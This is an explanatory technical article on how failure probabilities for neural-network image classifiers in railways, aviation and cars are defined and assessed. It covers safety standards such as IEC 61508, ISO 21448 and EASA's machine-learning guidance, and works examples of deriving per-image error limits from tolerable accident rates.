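# Quantified safety claims for neural-network perception, and how evidence about individual inputs can support them

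## Failure probability, operating conditions and neural-network perception

A quantified safety claim gives a number for how often a system, or one part of it, will fail in use. Engineers have made such claims about reactor shutdown systems, aircraft controls and railway signalling for decades. They now have to make them about neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large number of internal settings to example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Much of this work concerns perception, where a network called a classifier assigns each camera image to one of a few classes, such as "red signal" or "green signal".

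Suppose a railway supplier claims that its classifier will misread fewer than one in 10,000 of the signal images it meets in service. The supplier also has a mathematical proof that, for one photograph of a red signal, no combination of brightness changes of up to 1% per pixel will change the network's answer, a property called local robustness. The proof covers only that photograph and its near-copies, whereas the claim covers every image the train will meet. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses as a test case an underwater robot whose images have 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers per image. If each number can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 470,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera will record, and the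 rest do not occur equally often. The supplier therefore cannot argue from the proof to the claim without first stating which images the classifier will meet, and how often.

### Demands, hours and missions

A demand is one occasion on which a component must give a correct output. For a camera classifier, a demand is usually one image. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the component fails on a randomly chosen demand. The measure suits protection systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, which act only when something else goes wrong. For a system in continuous control, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers usually state a failure rate instead, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation.

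Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also list as options the chance of completing a whole mission without failure and the share of time a service is available. They treat the choice of measure as a matter of judgement. For instance, failures of flight controls are most dangerous at take-off and landing, so a figure per flight may make more sense than a figure per hour.

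The unit matters a good deal when comparing targets. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) compared the usual target for airliner flight control, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, with the one failure in 10,000 demands required of some nuclear protection systems, and called the nuclear figure relatively modest. A shutdown system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 that the plant calls on once a year will fail about once in 10,000 years, but a camera image classifier with the same pfd that reads ten images a second will get one wrong about every 17 minutes. Whether one wrong image does any harm depends on the rest of the train.

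### Weighting errors by how often they will occur

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a component meets in use. With it, the failure probability of a classifier has an exact definition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, adapted the pfd to classifiers under the name pmi, the probability of misclassification per input:

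pmi = Σₓ Op(x) · I(x)

Here Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. The sum is over all possible inputs, and an integral replaces it when inputs vary continuously. Dong and colleagues also interpret the pmi as the long-run proportion of inputs that the network would misclassify if they were drawn independently from the operational profile.

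An example with invented figures shows the effect of the weighting. Two railway lines use the same classifier, and its error rate depends only on the light.

| Condition | Error rate | Share of images, line A | Contribution to pmi, line A | Share of images, line B | Contribution to pmi, line B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.001% | 90% | 0.0009% | 85% | 0.00085% |
| Rain | 0.05% | 9% | 0.0045% | 10% | 0.005% |
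| Low sun | 2% | 1% | 0.02% | 5% | 0.1% |
| All conditions | | | 0.0254% | | 0.10585% |

On line A the pmi is about 1 in 3,900, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the 1% of images with the sun in the lens. On line B it is about 1 in 945. The network is the same on both lines, so the difference comes from the operating conditions. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software in 1993. When people speak loosely of a product's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and the same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another.

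The definition counts all errors equally, which is not always what a safety engineer wants. Dong and colleagues worked through an exercise set by Siemens Mobility, a rail-technology company, in which a network classifies points on a square and the assessor must bound the probability that it gets the next point wrong. They note that if the points stood for traffic lights, reading red as green would be a safety failure, while reading green as red would only hurt performance. Setting I(x) to 1 only for dangerous errors makes the sum the probability of a dangerous misreading, and the reasoning about it does not change.

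### The same quantity under another name

Machine-learning researchers have their own term for how badly a network does on data it has not seen, the generalisation error. It is the average loss over new inputs, where a loss is a penalty for a wrong answer. The simplest penalty, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Write N(x) for the network's answer, f(x) for the true label, and 1{…} for a function that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. Then:

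generalisation error = Σₓ Op(x) · 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)}

The network misclassifies x exactly when N(x) differs from f(x), so this sum and the pmi agree term by term. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) used this identity to connect the two fields. The number a developer tries to reduce in training is the pfd used in IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems.

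One minus a network's accuracy on a test set is therefore an estimate of a safety quantity, the pmi, provided the test images represent the operational profile, as Zhao and Huang's group pointed out in 2021. Often they don't, because developers tend to collect balanced data, with similar numbers from every category. They want the network to do well on all categories and may not yet know how customers will use it. A test set with equal thirds of daylight, rain and low sun would put the error of the classifier in the table at about 0.68%, some 27 times its true pmi on line A. A test set without any low sun would put it at about 0.0055%, nearly five times too low, which is the dangerous kind of mistake and can't be detected from the score alone.

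The identity also assumes that each image has one true label. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, restate the formula and point out that people label some images differently. This disagreement leaves some error that training cannot remove, although better data collection may reduce it.

### Why a fixed network has a failure probability at all

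After training, a network of the kind considered here is a fixed function that always gives the same answer for the same image, so it can seem odd to speak of its probability of failure. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall arguments from some thirty years earlier with software experts who held that programs fail "systematically" and that a probability of failure was therefore meaningless.

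Software failures can be systematic and still have a probability. "Systematic" means only that a program, including a neural network, that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances return. Nobody can foresee all the inputs of the coming year, and nobody knows which of the untried ones the program gets wrong. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2000 that the word describes how a fault turns into a failure, whereas the user is interested in when failures will occur. Similarly, if some of the balls in a bag are permanently marked, there is still a probability of drawing a marked one.

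The bag also helps to separate uncertainty about the next image from uncertainty about the pmi. Someone with the operational profile and a complete list of the images that the network misreads could compute the pmi exactly, but would still not know whether the next image was on the list. Because nobody has such a list, the pmi is also unknown, and an assessor can only be more or less sure of its value.

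### Probability and confidence

Bishop and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory (uncertainty in the world) and the second epistemic (uncertainty in beliefs about the world). The pfd expresses aleatory uncertainty, while confidence expresses epistemic uncertainty, as the strength of the evidence for a stated pfd. More testing can raise confidence without changing the pfd.

In one example, a system gets through 4,602 test demands without a failure. An assessor may then claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, because a system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of passing every test. The pfd is how likely the system is to fail on a given demand, while the confidence is how strongly the tests support the claimed limit, so neither figure can replace the other. The calculation also assumes that the tests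 resemble real operation and that the testers notice every failure. Doubt about either assumption lowers the confidence by an amount that is much harder to compute.

The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s depended on this difference. The software-based protection system was supposed to have a pfd no worse than 1 in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence, although they had not found that the software failed too often. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later testing supported it.

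Such doubt is worth taking seriously. In a workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that costly analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", and adds that human wickedness is not the problem. The slides give this as a premise, not a measured rate. Still, when a claimed pfd has no confidence attached, the reader cannot tell whether it is well supported or just hopeful.

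### Three forms of claim

Developers put such numbers into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. A failure probability can take three forms in a safety case, all of which appear in the 2020 framework by Zhao and Banks's group.

One form of claim is an upper bound with a stated confidence, such as "the pmi is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence". It suits a requirement that sets a fixed maximum. It leaves a 5% chance that the pmi is above the bound, and it doesn't limit how far above.

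Another is the expected pfd, the average of the possible pfd values, each weighted by the assessor's belief in it. This equals the assessor's overall probability that the next demand will fail, so it is the natural number to use in a risk calculation for the whole train or plant. It can be much higher than the value the assessor thinks most likely. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives an example in which a hypothetical assessor's best guess is a pfd of 0.003, but the expected pfd is 0.01 because the assessor's beliefs spread widely around that guess, with a long tail towards higher values. The paper also reports how 12 experts judged a real safety function from a published case study. Three had strong doubts about it. The others were about 90% confident that the function met safety integrity level 2, a grade in IEC 61508 with a ceiling of one failure in 100 demands,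 but their expected pfd was equal to that ceiling.

We can infer even less about the average pfd from a bound alone. If an assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and specifies nothing else, the worst case consistent with that belief assigns the remaining 1% probability to a system that always fails. The expected pfd is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the bound, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

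The third form is the chance of passing the next t demands without a failure. If the pfd is known and failures are independent, this chance is (1 − pfd)ᵗ. Even a classifier with 99% accuracy has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, chance of getting 1,000 images right in a row. With a pmi of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99% for 100 images but only 37% for 10,000. To have a 99% chance of getting a million images right in a row, a classifier needs a pmi of about 1 in 100 million.

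When the pfd is uncertain, the assessor has to find the probability of t demands without failure by averaging (1 − pfd)ᵗ over the possible values. Putting the expected pfd into the formula gives a different answer. Suppose an assessor thinks a system is equally likely to be perfect or to have a pfd of 1 in 5,000. The expected pfd is 1 in 10,000, which would give 100,000 demands without failure a probability of about 0.005%. The correct probability is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the system is perfect.

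The third form's assumption that errors are independent is its weak point for cameras, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. A low sun that spoils one frame will probably spoil the next hundred. Suppose that errors come only in solid blocks of 100 images, and that each block has a 1% chance of being bad. The pmi is still 1%, but the chance of 1,000 correct images in a row is now 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, compared with 0.004% for independent errors. The longer correct runs don't help a system that relies on the next few frames to correct a wrong one, because those frames are usually wrong too. Zhao and Banks's group said they believed that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but asked for further, preferably conservative, study. Applying that belief to video requires either separate evidence or a definition of a demand as one whole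 approach to a signal, including all its frames.

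## What safety standards require, and where they give numbers

The limit in a claim like the railway supplier's usually comes from a standard. The most general one, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers safety functions, each of which guards against a particular hazard, for instance by stopping a train before a red signal. Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 (strictest), and each level has a range of failure probabilities or failure rates. Europe's railway standards use the same four levels but attach them to a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a function may give rise to a hazard. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written at the train manufacturer Alstom, lists the railway rates in the last column.

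| SIL | IEC 61508, low demand: average pfd | IEC 61508, high demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Railways: tolerable hazard rate per hour and function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Low demand means that the plant or vehicle needs the function no more than once a year. For anything more frequent, IEC 61508 sets a failure rate per hour. The two scales meet at about one demand a year. A function with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and one demand a year fails about once in 1,000 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, and both figures lie at the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Demand frequency depends on how often a hazard requires the function, not on how often the electronics run. An airbag is a low-demand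 function because the car rarely needs it, even though its controller runs whenever the car does.

SIL 4 allows one dangerous failure in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years of continuous operation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that on the Copenhagen metro, the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3.

### Working back from the accident

Engineers choose a SIL by working back from the accident rate that can be tolerated. In an example with invented figures, the pressure in a chemical vessel would rise dangerously once in five years if nothing stopped it, and the operator can tolerate a rupture once in 10,000 years. Protection must cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. If an automatic shutdown system does this alone, its pfd may be no higher than 1 in 2,000, which is in the SIL 3 band. If the vessel also has a relief valve that fails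 one time in 100, independently of the shutdown system, the shutdown system only has to cut the frequency by a further factor of 20. Its pfd may then be as high as 1 in 20, so SIL 1 is enough. The same equipment can therefore need a different SIL in a different plant.

IEC 61508 leaves companies and regulators to decide how often an accident is tolerable, which is a judgement about harm. In the standard's example matrix, an accident with several deaths is unacceptable if it happens more than once in 100,000 years, and acceptable without further argument only if it happens less often than once in 10 million years. Between those rates, the operator has to weigh the cost of reducing the risk further against the improvement.

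### Random and systematic faults

When engineers calculate a figure to compare with the band, they count only random hardware faults, although the bands seem to cover everything that could make a safety function fail, including its software. A random hardware fault occurs when a part such as a relay or sensor wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment. The manufacturer can estimate how often this happens from records of thousands of identical parts.

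Software fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, not because it wears out, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle adaptation of IEC 61508, defines a systematic failure as one with a "certain cause" that engineers can remove only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar (quoted in Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). Developers correct the mistakes they find, so records of past mistakes don't give a simple rate for those that remain. Most standards therefore prescribe how developers should work, with stricter methods at higher safety levels.

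In IEC 61508, each component has a systematic capability rating, and the lowest rating caps the SIL of the whole function. A function whose hardware meets the SIL 4 failure rate is still only a SIL 2 function if its software developers used SIL 2 methods. When a supplier calls software SIL 3, the label describes those methods, and usually nobody has measured whether the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The argument can easily become circular, with software counting as SIL 3 because its developers followed the SIL 3 process.

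Khlaaf says that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the underlying design mistakes. The first claim is more open to dispute than the second, because systematic failures still have a probability, as Littlewood and Strigini argued. Whether assessors should insist on an estimate of that probability for ordinary software is a long-running dispute. The second claim is hard to dispute, because a programmer can't tell from a failure rate which line of code to change.

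### How three standards grade software

Part 3 of IEC 61508 consists largely of tables of techniques, each marked as recommended or highly recommended at particular SILs. One technique is test coverage, the share of a program that the tests have exercised. Tests that run every statement are highly recommended from SIL 2, and tests that take every branch from SIL 3. SIL 4 adds a stricter criterion, MC/DC, under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Developers must justify omitting a highly recommended technique.

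Under ISO 26262, engineers assign automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, according to how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. For random hardware faults at ASIL D, the target is less than one violation of a safety goal in 100 million hours. For software, the standard prescribes methods, with more rigour required at higher ASILs, but sets no target failure rate. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the ASIL procedure to the perception network of a self-driving car. One of the hazards is a collision after the network misses an object in unfamiliar conditions. The matching safety goal is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios, but it doesn't specify an acceptable rate of missed objects.

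Aviation also has a numerical limit for the aircraft's systems, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not apply that limit to the software itself. It assigns software a level from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26, and most concern plans, requirements, reviews and tests. Under DO-178C, a software level does not imply a failure rate, so a safety assessor can't derive a rate from the level and use it in the aircraft's risk calculation like the failure rate of a hardware part.

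### Where the standards do count software failures

One exception is IEC 61508, which includes probabilistic testing among its recommended techniques. An annex to part 7 sets out the statistics behind figures such as the 4,602 failure-free demands in the earlier example. The annex requires representative inputs, reliable detection of failures, and runs that are independent of each other. These conditions are harder to meet for a camera than for a reactor shutdown system that reads a few dozen sensors.

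The other route, proven in use, relies on a component's service record instead of evidence about its development. IEC 61508 requires an analysis of operating experience with one specific configuration, in conditions close enough to those of the new application, to show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the SIL. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for the service record. A candidate for ASIL D must have an observed incident rate below one per billion hours, with 70% confidence, which requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without an incident. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would take a little over three years to accumulate those hours.

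A proven-in-use argument suits a component that doesn't change. Developers tend to retrain neural networks when new data come in, and retraining can change every parameter, so the old version's operating hours don't automatically count for the new one. A developer could freeze the network for three years, but would then have to leave known errors in place.

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022, goes furthest toward requiring numerical targets. It covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken and the software works as specified, for instance when low sun blinds a camera. The developer sets an acceptance criterion for harm and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of driving hours without a certain kind of dangerous behaviour.

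This example of the arithmetic uses invented figures for a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. The developer decides that false braking may cause at most one serious injury in 100 million hours. It estimates that one false braking in ten happens with another car close behind, that one following driver in ten fails to avoid a collision in those cases, and that one in ten of those collisions causes a serious injury. One false braking in 1,000 therefore causes a serious injury, so the car may brake falsely at most once in 100,000 hours. To support this rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 hours of representative driving without a single false braking.

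ISO 21448 supplies this method but leaves the acceptance criterion to the developer. The result depends on the three conditional estimates as much as on the hours driven. If the chance of a car close behind were actually three in ten, the same 300,000 hours would support only a limit on the injury rate three times as high. The target applies to the behaviour of the whole car and doesn't set an error rate for a perception network inside it.

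### Why these methods fit a trained network badly

Software methods depend on someone being able to write down what the program should do, divide it into smaller requirements and trace each one to lines of code. Nobody can do this for a program that recognises pedestrians in an array of pixels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully with requirements broken down in this way.

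A neural network can be checked exhaustively if its specification gives the right output for each of a manageable number of inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system's designers computed the right advice for each combination of distance, angle and other variables, and stored it in a lookup table. Because the full system's tables are too big for current aircraft computers, Christensen's group trained neural networks to reproduce simplified ones. They then checked every entry and stored the ones the network got wrong in a small correction table. The best networks matched at least 97% of the entries, and the correction table supplied the rest, so the two together gave the right advice for every entry. A railway can't do this for its camera, because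 no table could hold an entry for every possible image.

Test coverage fails for a different reason. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and a single image will execute almost all of it. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers that the loop multiplies, so a supplier could reach full statement coverage with one image and learn almost nothing about how the network will handle another.

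In ordinary software development, developers are also expected to fix a known fault in a safety function before release, or at least explain it. If a classifier has 99% accuracy on 10,000 test images, its developers know which 100 images it gets wrong. They can retrain it on those images, but retraining may create errors elsewhere, and some errors nearly always remain. The assessor therefore has to ask how often the known errors will occur in service, which is a question about the pmi.

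Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted machine learning into conventional aviation methods up to level C, for selected uses such as reading runway signs, but they conclude that more critical functions need dedicated methods.

Measured error rates, on the other hand, look poor compared with the figures in the table at the start of this section. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that developers typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, well short of the railway hazard rates, and give this need for trust as the reason railways do not use AI in safety-critical roles. The gap is real, although accuracy is measured per image and hazard rates are measured per hour and function. At ten images a second, 99% accuracy means about 360 errors an hour, not all of which create a hazard.

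### What the newer documents ask for

Committees have been filling the gap since about 2020, mostly by asking for evidence about data, generalisation and robustness. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, deals with AI in safety functions generally and sorts AI components by how far existing safety standards can cover them. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, it also says that code coverage does not work for learned models, and recommends protective system designs and runtime monitoring (checks on the network while it operates). As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. In 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues described it as still under development.

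For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which a committee can issue before full international agreement. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Pavlitska and colleagues rate its guidance on risks specific to machine learning as the most comprehensive among the standards they compared. It directly covers weak generalisation and robustness, with remedies such as redundancy, robustness tests and additional training data. Developers have to set safety requirements for the AI component and argue that the evidence meets them. The specification has no table like the one for SILs that fixes the acceptable error rate in advance.

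UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address. Pavlitska's group notes that these include networks' vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs. The standard also calls for indicators that track whether the safety case's claims hold once the vehicle is in service. The developer chooses the numbers and must defend them to an independent assessor.

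### EASA's objective on generalisation

The most direct request for a number comes from aviation. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which lists objectives for companies seeking approval. Objective LM-04 reads in full: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."

EASA's explanation starts with the generalisation gap G, the difference between the error rate on the training data and the error rate to expect in operation. The bound takes this form:

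P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap between training error and operational error that the applicant allows for, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong because the training data were unrepresentative. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the applicant would claim with 95% confidence that the operational error rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the training error. Adding ε to the training error gives an upper bound on the pmi that holds with confidence 1 − δ. LM-04 does not set ε or δ, and the bound holds only if the training data come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

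Statistical learning theory offers formulas for ε. One of EASA's examples uses the VC dimension d, a measure of how complicated a set of data a type of model can fit, together with the number n of training examples:

G < √( [d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

For a network with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for image recognition, and one million training images, the right-hand side is about 0.83. The bound would therefore allow a network with no training errors to misread 83% of the images in service. Ten million images reduce the figure to 0.55, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 124 billion. EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

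In the meantime, EASA suggests computing a bound from test data. This bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, but the applicant needs a large test set as well as the training set. With this approach, LM-04 amounts to a familiar requirement to measure the error rate on independent, representative inputs and state an upper limit with a confidence level. Under Objective LM-09, the applicant then feeds the measured performance back into the safety assessment. Under Objective LM-14, the applicant checks the promised bound against the test data, which adds little if the bound came from the same data.

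Christensen and colleagues read EASA's objectives more strictly, arguing that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy them because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour on every input. They are right about that limit, but LM-04 requires a bound that may fail with probability δ, which a test set can support. Their reading fits the neighbouring objectives better, since these require the applicant to verify that the network is stable throughout its intended operating conditions and robust in adverse ones. For robustness, EASA considers formal methods promising, including mathematical proofs such as the supplier's, but observes that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". Generalisation and robustness are separate objectives in Issue 02.

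None of this is binding yet. EASA describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. An EASA-funded research project reported on generalisation guarantees in 2024, and EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the findings will support future rules. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to further techniques and to systems that work with little or no human involvement.

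EASA is developing the formal rules separately. Its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA intends to extend the resulting framework later to other areas of aviation. The comment period closed in March, and in September the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses and a second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

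The corresponding industry standard is also late. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but Christensen's group still called the standard forthcoming in August 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases to follow by June 2027. Until the standard is published, EASA can apply its objectives through conditions it agrees with each applicant for a particular project.

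## From a tolerable accident rate to an error rate per image

None of these documents gives developers a target error rate for a neural network that interprets camera images. Engineers can derive one by starting from a tolerable accident rate, as they do when choosing a SIL, and dividing it among the vehicle's parts. This method is decades old and suits valves and relays. It is harder to apply to a camera-based network, because the network produces many outputs a second and most of its errors do no harm.

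### Choosing a target for the whole system

Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use to decide how much risk is acceptable. British law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so they must weigh the cost and effort of each further reduction. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar comparison for new medical devices. Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, a new system must not significantly raise the death rate of the population group whose natural death rate is lowest.

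Engineers can compare a new system with an existing one only if something similar has an accident record, and there may be no such record for a new kind of robot. Dong's group therefore favours average human performance as the benchmark for many learning-based systems. Researchers have studied targets for self-driving cars ranging from as safe as a human driver to 100 times safer, in measures such as deaths per mile. Making the car's target 100 times stricter also makes the limits for its parts, including the network, 100 times stricter, unless engineers add other protection.

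### From a hazard to a basic event

Dong's group worked through the next steps for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as pipelines and power cables and then docks by itself. They began with the properties a mission should have. The vehicle should recognise every object it was sent to inspect, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance from each object and dock safely.

They then carried out a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a technique from the chemical industry. A group of experts asks what would happen if each component or flow of data deviated from its design, using guide words such as "no value", "wrong value" and "too late". Misclassification is one cause of a wrong value in the data that pass from the object detector to the path planner. The consequences include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision and a failed inspection. The countermeasures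 include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping well clear when the classifier is uncertain. Because a countermeasure can create new properties to protect, the experts repeat the study until they find nothing new.

A HAZOP table often lists several causes and several consequences in one row, so engineers write out each path between them as a chain of events. One chain for the underwater vehicle runs from a misclassified object, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance. Engineers combine such chains into a fault tree, with the hazard at the top and component failures, called basic events, at the bottom. If any one of several events can cause the next, their probabilities roughly add, provided they are small, but if all of them must happen together, the probabilities multiply, provided the events are independent.

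The calculation can also start from the tolerable rate for the whole vehicle and derive a limit for the classifier. In this example with invented figures, the vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance on 10 missions in 10,000. Engineers set aside 8 of those for the thrusters, navigation and other causes, which leaves 2 for misclassification. If a sonar independently catches 98% of the cases in which the classifier mistakes an object for open water, the classifier can be allowed to make that mistake on one mission in 100. If the sonar catches only 90%, the limit is one mission in 500. Engineers try several such divisions, since a better sonar may cost less than a better network.

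Dong and colleagues could not complete this step for their vehicle with real data. They proposed basing the target on the performance of the human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles who would otherwise do the inspections, but warned that historical data might be lacking. They urged manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting it. The tolerable frequency at the top of the tree must be set before it can be divided among the basic events.

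### Wrong frames and missed signals

The basic event in the example is a misclassification that endangers a mission, and a single misclassified image rarely does. Suppose a train's camera function is allowed to fail dangerously once in 100 million hours, which is the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. At ten images a second, the camera takes 36,000 images an hour. If every misclassified image were dangerous, the pmi could be no higher than 10⁻⁸ / 36,000, or about 3 in 10 trillion. This calculation gives a misclassified image of an empty field the same weight as a missed red signal.

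A more useful unit is one approach to a red signal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the train meets two red signals an hour, and that a separate protection system stops it in 999 of every 1,000 cases when the camera function misses one. The camera function may then miss no more than one red signal in 200,000. The number of wrong images this allows depends on how the software combines the images from one approach.

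Suppose the software reports a red signal when at least three of five frames show it, and the network detects the signal in 95% of frames. The software misses the signal if three or more frames are wrong. If the frames fail independently, the probability of this is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

If the five frames fail independently, the software misses about 0.12% of signals. If they all succeed or fail together, voting doesn't help and the miss rate is 5%, about 43 times higher. Real cameras fall somewhere in between, and even a little dependence can greatly increase the miss rate. Suppose glare hides the signal in all five frames on 1% of approaches, and on the rest each frame fails independently 4% of the time. The network still detects the signal in about 95% of frames, but the software misses about 1.06% of signals, nine times as many as with independent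 frames.

The error rate allowed per frame also depends on how errors cluster. To miss only one red signal in 200,000 with this vote, the network could miss the signal in about 0.8% of frames if errors were independent between frames, but in only 0.0005% if the frames failed together. A per-frame requirement therefore needs to be supported by evidence about clustering.

Lowering the threshold would catch more signals but cause more false stops. If each frame independently has a 1% chance of being misread as red, requiring three red frames out of five gives a false stop in about one in 100,000 votes, while requiring only one gives a false stop in about one in 20.

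### A requirement for a runway-sign detector

Pai (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, carried out such a derivation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. He started from an existing safety assessment, which rated a malfunction of the alert as minor because pilots also look out for the signs themselves. The limit for a malfunction was therefore one in 1,000 flight hours. Under the fault tree, the network and its surrounding software could fail to confirm a sign on at most 4 in 10,000 flights. The assessment halved this figure because an average flight meets two signs, so the software may miss about one sign in 5,000.

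Pai notes that putting a network's errors into the fault tree departs from aviation practice, which includes only hardware failures. He justifies this by arguing that even a fixed network has a failure probability, which he defines in the same way as the pmi.

The software decides on the basis of 12 images. An aircraft taxiing at up to 30 knots must detect the sign within 85 metres. The pilot's three-second reaction time uses about 46 metres of this and braking about 20, which leaves 1.2 seconds, or 12 images at ten a second. The software confirms a sign if at least six of the images show it, so it misses the sign if seven or more fail. With a probability p of missing the sign in one image, and independent images, the formula is:

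P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The table gives the results for several values of p, along with the miss rate if all 12 images fail together.

| Sign missed in one image | Sign missed altogether, independent images | Sign missed altogether, images fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 |
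| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 20% | 1 in 256 | 1 in 5 |

The limit of one in 5,000 corresponds to a miss rate of 12.4% per image. Pai set the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. He then used a standard statistical inequality to calculate that a developer would need 26,393 independent test images to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half the margin, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. He also corrected an earlier analysis of the same system, which had allowed a miss rate of 19% per image and required five detections out of 12. According to the formula, that combination would miss about one sign in 2,500.

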